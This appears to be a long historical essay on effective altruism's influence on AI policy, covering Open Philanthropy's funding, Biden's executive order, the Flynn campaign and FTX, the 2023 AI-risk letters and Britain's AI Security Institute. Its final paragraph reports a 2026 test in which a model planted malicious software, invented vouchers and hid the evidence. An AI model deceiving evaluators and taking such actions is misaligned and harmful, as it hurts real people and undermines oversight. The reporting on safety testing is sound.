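The claim that RAND's drafts caused the reporting rules is an inference, since the White House had other advisers and could have reached similar rules without RAND. Crediting Open Philanthropy's money requires a further inference. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology risks inside government before RAND received these gifts, so the money probably paid for their time and staff more than it shaped their opinions. Cruz overstated the match in writing that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors and the possibility of holding a model back, and the reporting rules provided for neither.

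### Who pays the adviser

Bordelon's October article set off a national argument about Open Philanthropy's network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for *Fortune*, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is a little unfair, since Horizon named its fellows on its website and the grants were in a public database. But someone dealing with a Horizon fellow in a Senate office would have had to look up who funded Horizon.

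Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, let alone draft laws that might benefit the funder's backers. He had in mind Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that was separate in name only.

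Zwetsloot replied that Horizon has no policy goals, doesn't send fellows to particular offices and turns away donors who want specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its findings, and that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust for conflicts of interest. The senators' offices said fellows worked under senior staff and the senators made the decisions.

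These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion of greed, but a donor who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone, and who pays for the one person in an office who understands AI, can still change what the staff there worry about. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both said they didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Yet in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview, so this was at most a mild preference. Fellows have since published essays against both the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

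Other programmes, such as TechCongress, pay for technical fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said he would prefer the government to employ its own experts, partly so that company lobbyists couldn't overpower it. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

### Present harms and future ones

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the worries about catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress focuses on a technology only briefly and may pass just one law before losing interest, so time spent on the wrong danger is hard to get back.

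RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Levine said Open Philanthropy funded many people in AI policy who didn't share its concern about catastrophe.

The executive order mostly supports Hiday. It required agencies to take more than 100 actions, and it had sections on civil rights and workers as well as safety rules. Congress passed no broad AI law in these years, for either present or future dangers, so Venkatasubramanian's argument was never properly tested. Raji's complaint about unequal resources is easier to confirm. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and others briefed Congress on AI and civil rights, but they had no fellowship programme on Horizon's scale to support them.

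### Would licences protect the big companies?

Critics thought licensing suited both the funder's fears and the companies' interests. They worried about *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading firms. Raji thought only a few companies could meet the terms of a licence, which would entrench "existing monopolies". Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, which added to the suspicion.

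Levine argued that licensing would do the opposite, because rules for frontier models would put costs on companies with "vast resources", such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while exempting start-ups building less dangerous systems. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". The companies closest to Open Philanthropy therefore disagreed with each other, which is evidence against the view that the network was simply doing what they wanted.

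Levine is right about small companies that intend to stay small, but he is less convincing about a company that wants to catch up with the leaders. It would need a licence just as it started to compete with them, while the leaders would already have licences and the lawyers and safety teams that go with them. The size of the barrier would depend on details that Muehlhauser's list didn't cover, such as whether the regulator charged high fees or could refuse a licence for vague reasons.

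No licensing law passed. Cruz made much the same argument against Biden's reporting rules, warning that they would protect established firms. That argument is harder to make about reporting than about licensing, because a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations to train a model can easily cover the cost of a report.

### Cruz's letters and the Buchanan documents

In July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. The White House had announced that April that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's order, yet they had hired only about 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz wondered who had done the work. In his letter to Commerce, he suggested that the agencies had borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and asked for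 their names (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

This was a guess, and Cruz listed other explanations in the same letter, such as giving existing employees extra duties. His complaint about secrecy had better support, since agencies don't have to report the loans centrally and his committee's staff had already asked Commerce about them without getting an answer.

Cruz was careless about where the money came from. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presents fellows paid by Moskovitz as evidence that large AI companies were running policy "from the inside". In September, when Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had given money to OpenAI, not received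 money from it.

The September letter also presented the order as a censorship plan. RAND had held federal contracts to study misinformation, and Cruz expected "woke" safety standards to limit what AI could say. The reporting rules mostly concerned risks such as model theft, biological weapons, hacking and AI that copies itself. They also called for tests of whether a model could be used "to influence real or virtual events", which might cover propaganda, but they required a report of the results and didn't ban any speech.

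In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to give more details of Buchanan's loan to the White House. Matheny hired Buchanan, who was then running a CSET project, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

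Taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for Buchanan's time in government. The remaining complaint is that one former CSET leader hired another, and that CSET depended almost entirely on a single donor. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them.

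### After January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report training runs and clusters. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue or revoke one quickly.

Chip export controls have lasted longer. Semafor called Buchanan one of the main architects of the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Many effective altruists support such limits, but so do people who simply want to keep China's military behind, so the limits have much broader support than AI safety does. The Washington Examiner reports that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which seems to mean a later rule with worldwide limits that his administration dropped in May 2025. The older controls on China remained in place after that decision, though by the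 end of 2025 Trump had agreed to allow sales of some powerful chips there.

Horizon fellows have worked on the controls under both presidents. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it.

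The institutions have also outlasted the order. Open Philanthropy was still giving to RAND in May 2025. By late that year, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from Horizon.

The government also continues to test AI models. Biden's AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it was still offering companies voluntary checks of their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to take part, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026).

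The following month Trump signed his own AI order. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, it asks companies to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release, mainly to check for hacking abilities. Companies may refuse, and the order does not require licenses. But the same administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a stronger measure than anything in the reporting rules that RAND had helped write.

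## Carrick Flynn's campaign and the collapse of FTX, 2022

Fellows in congressional offices could advise legislators but couldn't vote. In early 2022 effective altruists tried to get one of their own, Carrick Flynn, elected to Congress. He ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth district, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of the advertising. Flynn lost by two to one in May, and FTX went bankrupt in November.

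### A candidate against pandemics

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, where a flood destroyed his family's home and left him homeless for a time. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then went to Yale Law School. He worked abroad for several years, co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, did research at Georgetown University and moved back to Oregon in 2020.

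Flynn said he was running mainly because of pandemics. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*, reports that he had studied them since 2015 and had helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal. Congress then dropped it from the 2021 infrastructure bill. Flynn called this "insanity" and wanted to go back and get it right.

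Flynn's website said his priorities included technology jobs, universal health care and cooperation between the parties. He promised high-tech manufacturing in Oregon and criticised land-use rules that he thought held back the economy. In his survey response for Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*, he listed jobs, pandemics, clean energy and abortion rights among his priorities, but not AI, which he had worked on for years.

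Effective altruists made the case for Flynn in their usual terms. In February, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been Flynn's boss at Oxford and now made biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forum post called "The best $5,800 I've ever donated", referring to the legal maximum. He told readers to give if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million of donations. That threshold implies that each maximum gift raised Flynn's chance of winning by about 1 in 8,600, a figure nobody could check.

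### About $1,100 a vote

Most of the money came through Bankman-Fried's *super PAC*, Protect Our Future. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which draws on Federal Election Commission filings, shows that the PAC spent $10,452,690 supporting Flynn and $935,705 attacking his main rival, the state legislator Andrea Salinas.

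Salinas won 26,101 votes (37 per cent) and Flynn 13,052 (18 per cent) in a field of nine, according to Oregon's official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. She beat him in all five counties, including Yamhill, where he lived.

| Spending on Flynn's side | Amount | Per Flynn vote |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 | $801 |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 | $72 |
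| Justice Unites Us | $846,000 | $65 |
| House Majority PAC | about $1 million | about $77 |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1,147,786 | $88 |
| Total | about $14.4 million | about $1,100 |

The campaign's own figure comes from ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the total at $1,217 a vote, apparently using an unfinished count, compared with about $101 a vote for Salinas.

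Justice Unites Us described itself as a super PAC for Asian American and Pacific Islander politics, but at that point it had spent money only on supporting Flynn, who is white, and its only donor was Protect Our Future. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) explains that the group began spending in April, so it didn't have to name its donor until after the primary. The group first named a health care charity that knew nothing about the money, and later called this a "typo".

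House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in the House, normally stays out of primaries. On 11 April news broke that it was buying about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Six of his opponents jointly condemned the decision, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called it "flat-out wrong". The PAC said that backing Flynn would help Democrats win a House majority. Bankman-Fried had given it $6 million on 4 April, according to OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*. Flynn's rivals had suspected a deal, but the timing doesn't prove there was one.

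### Why Flynn lost

Local reporters thought Flynn had hardly campaigned. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. He annoyed environmentalists by criticising protections for the spotted owl and expressing sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had blocked a state climate law. In April, Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted in Oregon* (2022) found that he had voted in two of the last 30 elections open to him. His spokesperson, Avital Balwit, replied that he had spent many of those years abroad.

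The money became an issue. Cody Reynolds, another candidate, who was paying for his own campaign with a cryptocurrency fortune, told NPR that "if Carrick Flynn wins this race, democracy is dead", in a report carried by Michigan Public (2022).

The main post-mortem by an effective altruist, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, was surprisingly cheerful. It said that second place out of nine seemed a good result for someone with no local connections, and that a candidate who had first held local office would probably have won. Its guess was that over 30 per cent of American effective altruists could have a better than one in five chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly. It also warned that enthusiasm had damaged members' judgement. When a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 per cent chance each, some members took this to mean that the race would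 be close, though the odds could just as easily have meant that nobody knew who would win.

A local Democratic organiser replied in the comments that voters had seen as many as three Flynn adverts in an hour of television and still couldn't say what he had done. People asked her group what his website meant by saying that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs". Salinas had a record on health care, guns and the environment. The filings listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family as donors to his campaign, and more than 750 contributions from Oregon to Salinas. The organiser also objected to the attack adverts, one of which treated a $250 donation from a drug company as financing Salinas's campaign. She feared the adverts would help the Republican in November, but Salinas won the seat.

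The organiser's account seems more convincing. The donor counts were public before the vote, so anyone deciding whether to give $5,800 could have checked them. The forum's estimate of how many members could reach Congress is hard to reconcile with Flynn's result, since he outspent every other candidate and got half as many votes as the winner.

It is harder to say whether the money helped. Protect Our Future also backed candidates with experience in office, such as Lucy McBath in Georgia and Jasmine Crockett in Texas, and several of them won. But a super PAC that picks strong candidates will have a good record even if its adverts have no effect.

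### Guarding Against Pandemics and the straw donors

Flynn's race was part of a larger effort by Bankman-Fried and his younger brother, Gabe, to promote pandemic prevention. In 2020 Gabe founded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that could keep its donors secret but named Sam as a major one. It endorsed Flynn, and its employee Michael Sadowsky was also president of Protect Our Future. The brothers first asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics and got nothing close to it, according to a Puck report quoted by Election Law Blog. They then put $12 million into a California ballot initiative and turned to elections. Diamond's *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic* reports that their network spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention from October 2021.

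Protect Our Future spent $28,196,146 in the 2022 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. About two-fifths of that went to Flynn's race. Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC that FTX* puts Bankman-Fried's disclosed political donations in 2021 and 2022 at about $38 million, mostly to Democrats. He talked about spending $1 billion in 2024.

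Other FTX money was better hidden. In Vermont's Democratic primary for the House, Guarding Against Pandemics at first favored the lieutenant governor, Molly Gray. Puck reports that Gabe and his colleagues stopped favoring her after a disappointing video call. A super PAC that apparently had no money then spent more than $1 million from Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive, to help her rival, Becca Balint, who won. The Intercept (2022) reports that American Dream, a committee linked to FTX, spent $2.4 million to support a Republican congressman from Illinois, who lost his primary.

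Prosecutors later treated part of this giving as a crime. American law forbids *straw donations*, in which one person gives another's money under their own name, because they hide the real donor. Ryan Salame, a former FTX executive, pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. According to the Department of Justice, he and his co-conspirators made over 300 illegal contributions worth tens of millions of dollars, using straw donors or company funds. Prosecutors put the whole scheme at over $100 million, according to Courthouse News' *Former FTX executive Ryan Salame sentenced to 7.5 years for election donor scheme*.

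Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried before trial because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas (Fortune, 2024). He gave to Protect Our Future in his own name, so those gifts weren't straw donations, although prosecutors argued that FTX's political money came from its customers.

The Justice Department said the illegal donations were meant to improve Bankman-Fried's standing in Washington and win favourable laws for FTX. Even if his interest in pandemics was sincere, effective altruists who welcomed his political spending were also helping his business, because every politician he supported knew where the money came from.

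### The money disappears

FTX held customers' money while they traded cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which had been secretly using those deposits. In early November 2022 customers became nervous and tried to withdraw their money all at once. FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his whole fortune over time. *Fortune* (2022) put its peak at more than $22 billion, over eight times the recorded grants to the movement's causes between 2012 and 2022. His estimated wealth was still $15.6 billion on 7 November, according to Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post*, but almost all of it was gone within days.

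The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for longtermist giving, had opened that February with the aim of giving between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Nick Beckstead ran it and William MacAskill advised it. On 10 November its whole team, including Balwit, resigned and said the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised.

Some grantees had already hired people. Devex reported that the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation was looking for new donors after counting on several years of support. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups affected by the collapse, but it couldn't replace a fortune of that size.

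Charities that had received the money risked having to repay it, even if they had already spent it in good faith. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover recent gifts, because the company got nothing of equal value in return and owes the money to its creditors. The news organisation ProPublica (2022) decided to return the $1.6 million it had received from a $5 million grant. Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX sources in 2022. The administrators also sold assets, including FTX's stake in Anthropic, to repay customers.

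In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The following March a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years for His Orchestration of Multiple Fraudulent Schemes*.

### Did effective altruism lead to the fraud?

Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known example of earning to give. MacAskill had suggested the idea to him when he was a student, and he went into finance to pursue it. He later worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism. When FTX failed, critics concluded that a philosophy of doing the most good had taught him that the ends justify the means.

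Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest remaining donor, thought that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*).

The best evidence for the charge is what Bankman-Fried said about risk. Most people become more careful as they get richer, because a second billion improves their lives much less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that this doesn't apply to people who give their money away, because the world's problems are so large that the last billion does nearly as much good as the first. He concluded that they should take any bet with a positive expected value.

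In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent. But the chance that anything still exists after ten rounds is 0.51 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 840. Beckstead had called this problem a paradox in his thesis, and Bankman-Fried accepted the answer that worries most people.

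Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. Cryptonewz's *Judge Sentences FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 Years in Prison* reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan saw the same way of thinking in the crime. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had weighed the gain from getting away with it against the consequences of getting caught, adjusted for the odds, and that this was "his nature."

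MacAskill replied within days that the movement had always told people to be honest and respect ordinary moral limits, and that Bankman-Fried must have thought he was above them. Earlier writing supports the first claim. MacAskill's 2019 definition of effective altruism ruled out violating moral constraints, and two months before the collapse Holden Karnofsky had warned that trying to maximise anything is dangerous. Thousands of people had read the same books and not stolen from anyone, and many financiers with no background in philosophy have committed fraud.

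Some defenders argued instead that the fraud failed by utilitarian standards, since it ruined customers, stranded charities and disgraced the movement. This reply is weaker because it implies that Bankman-Fried misjudged the odds, and that a better-planned theft might have been acceptable. Only a firm rule against stealing avoids that conclusion, and a utilitarian needs a further argument for keeping that rule when breaking it seems likely to do more good.

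Moskovitz's verdict therefore looks about right. Nothing in effective altruism recommended fraud, but it gave Bankman-Fried, who already liked enormous risks, a moral reason to take them, and effective altruists admired him for the results. They had also long measured donations more carefully than how donors' businesses affected other people. Critics had made the same point about bankers years earlier.

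### What the leaders knew

*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former Alameda staff had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. They accused him of dishonesty, careless accounting and inappropriate relationships with employees. By the time of these warnings, a large part of Alameda's staff had quit.

These warnings came before FTX existed or in its first months, so they can't have been about the theft of FTX customers' money. MacAskill has said he knew nothing of the fraud. But the complaints concerned honesty and bookkeeping, which mattered most in someone who would later manage billions of dollars of other people's money. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud, which is some excuse. But they hadn't heard from the people who left, and they weren't presenting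 Bankman-Fried as a moral example.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and it found no evidence that anyone at the charity, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, had known about the fraud. Britain's Charity Commission held its own inquiry and found that the British trustees had acted properly to protect the charity's money after the collapse. Mintz's full report was never published, as with OpenAI's inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal. Mintz's remit was also limited to who had known about the fraud. Neither inquiry explained why the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried after the warnings, which some members had wanted investigated.

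### Politics after FTX

After Flynn's defeat, the forum's post-mortem reported one consolation: bad press about him and his donor hadn't harmed effective altruism, because his opponents had attacked the cryptocurrency money and ignored the philosophy. Six months later, the donor and the philosophy appeared in the same headlines, and candidates and charities had a reason to avoid being associated with effective altruism. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from Guarding Against Pandemics that November, according to InfluenceWatch. The cause lost the leader of its main lobbying group and its largest political donor within weeks.

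Relying on one donor had been a mistake in both the election and philanthropy. Flynn couldn't show voters that he was independent of Bankman-Fried, who had paid for most of his adverts, and the Future Fund's grantees couldn't pay their staff when FTX failed. Yet the collapse also left the movement more dependent on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, because it had no other donor of comparable size.

Some members had turned against electoral politics before FTX failed. A July 2022 forum post was titled *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*. Policy work in Washington looked safer, since a fellow or a think tank has to win the confidence of a few officials rather than 26,000 voters. Open Philanthropy had been paying for that work since 2019, so FTX's collapse didn't cause the move to policy, but it removed the most visible alternative.

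The reluctance didn't last. By June 2026 the forum had a post called *Coming Around To Political Donations*, and donors worried about AI were funding super PACs again.

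## Public warnings and the British government, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release created widespread public interest in a subject many effective altruists had worked on for years. People who had never read Bostrom could try the chatbot at home and wonder where the technology was heading. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and within weeks researchers who had mostly discussed the dangers of AI among themselves were warning about them in public.

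Rapidly rising investment added to the alarm. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and government adviser, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He expected 10 to 100 times as much investment in the models due in 2024, and thought that even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

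### A pause and a single sentence

The first big warning came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2015 conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind about AI. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

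The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests applying the pause to training runs above a set amount of computation, the kind of threshold that Biden's executive order used seven months later. FLI wasn't asking anyone to switch off existing systems or stop AI research in general. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The letter reached social media too early, and pranksters added false names before FLI had a proper way of checking signatures.

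On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice their worst fears and that a short text might help. *Statement on AI Extinction* says the organisers also hoped to make extinction a respectable topic for public debate.

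| | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Organiser's main backers | Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder; earlier, Elon Musk | Open Philanthropy; FTX before it failed |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, then regulation | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All signed |
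| Signatories with EA ties | Tallinn, Tegmark | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Hendrycks |
| Signatories outside the movement | Steve Wozniak of Apple | Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben |

Several signatories don't fit clearly into either group. Musk had praised MacAskill's 2022 book as close to his own philosophy but never belonged to the movement. Bengio and Russell weren't effective altruists either, though both ran research institutes that had received Open Philanthropy grants. Most of the other well-known signatories of the May statement, such as the congressman Ted Lieu and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, had no visible link to the movement. The movement had helped fund the organisation that collected the signatures, but by 2023 worry about AI had spread far beyond it.

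No leading company paused. Musk signed the March letter and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Two of xAI's co-founders signed the May statement. Among the letter's other results, FLI pointed to UNESCO's use of it to press governments on AI ethics and another group's request, in the same week, that the US Federal Trade Commission stop new GPT releases. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. In 2025 FLI published a tougher statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be made safe and the public supported it. More than 134,000 people signed it.

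The company chiefs could easily sign the May statement because it didn't require them to do anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, and its makers might welcome rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. These motives don't explain why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely. They also don't explain why Meta's leaders, who had similar commercial interests, didn't sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out.

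The other main complaint was that both texts distracted from harm AI was already doing. The first paper FLI cited in its letter was by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who promptly objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and was too lenient toward today's companies. FLI replied that it cared about both present and future harms and had supported the European Union's AI Act.

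### Who advised Sunak

In June, days after the extinction statement, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international AI summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as then in a "state of panic". The same month, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI", took charge of a new government taskforce. It had £100 million and was modelled on the country's Covid vaccine taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. TIME reports that Clifford had helped design the new taskforce.

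When Hogarth arrived, the technology department employed one researcher on the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put his PhD on hold to join. Eleven weeks later Hogarth had a team with more than 50 years' experience between them, and had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), names seven advisers:

- Paul Christiano, who had once advised Open Philanthropy and now ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was the only one with close ties to effective altruism.
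- Bengio and Clifford brought knowledge of AI research and technology companies.
- Anne Keast-Butler, head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and two other senior officials came from national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

The movement was better represented among the taskforce's six outside partners. Four had received money from Open Philanthropy: ARC's testing team, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, where Jeff Alstott was the main contact. The other two were a cybersecurity firm and a group that studies how the public can help govern technology.

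In September Politico reported that "Silicon Valley doomers" close to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans for AI, and raised concerns about ARC in particular. The Citizens, a campaigning non-profit, then published its own investigation in Byline Times, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). It reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping to plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from EA funders and had helped Bengio's institute in Montreal obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. It also found that two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company, which points to commercial influence more than to effective altruism. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) blamed commercial influence and effective altruism together for putting a distant apocalypse ahead of present harms on the agenda.

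The department didn't answer the questions in Byline Times. The taskforce had already said its appointments would follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. After the summit, Emran Mian, the official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the supposed divide between people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". Clifford said bias counted as a safety risk too. At the summit, the government's researchers had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class.

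The reporters were right about the links, but links alone don't show who changed Sunak's mind. Clifford's case for the summit was largely about security risks, such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, which GCHQ could understand without help from philosophers. Effective altruism probably had more influence on how the government responded than on Sunak's change of mind. Few people in 2023 knew how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and the movement's funders had been paying many of them for years. A government that wanted such a team within weeks was bound to hire from that group, and the people it hired brought their views on which dangers to test for.

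### Two days at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. All 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. They also commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited Sunak with trying to lead but noted complaints about the short guest list and the gloomy agenda.

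The most practical result was an agreement by nine AI companies to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had little competition, but would be under pressure to hurry now that rivals were close behind. Companies also know too little about terrorism and espionage to test for the worst threats themselves. China took part in the other talks but not the one on testing, which Britain limited to countries it trusted on security.

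Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was binding. Clifford admitted that companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The companies also weren't handing over their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Testers would use each model in the form the public would get.

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with £100 million for its first two financial years and a promise to maintain that rate of funding until 2030. Three months later a House of Lords committee concluded that Britain had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that the danger of regulatory capture was "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

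### The institute in 2026

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. It has survived a change of governing party, unlike Biden's executive order. It says it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They test models for hacking, biological weapons and attempts to escape human control, and they study how AI persuades people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister and once worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Carrick Flynn co-founded.

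The AI Security Institute cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, so its influence depends on what it finds and who listens. In one 2026 hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious software, invented people to vouch for it and then hid the evidence. The discovery was valuable, but the test also went wrong, because the model was acting against real people and organisations outside the institute. The institute published an incident report and tightened the security of its tests.

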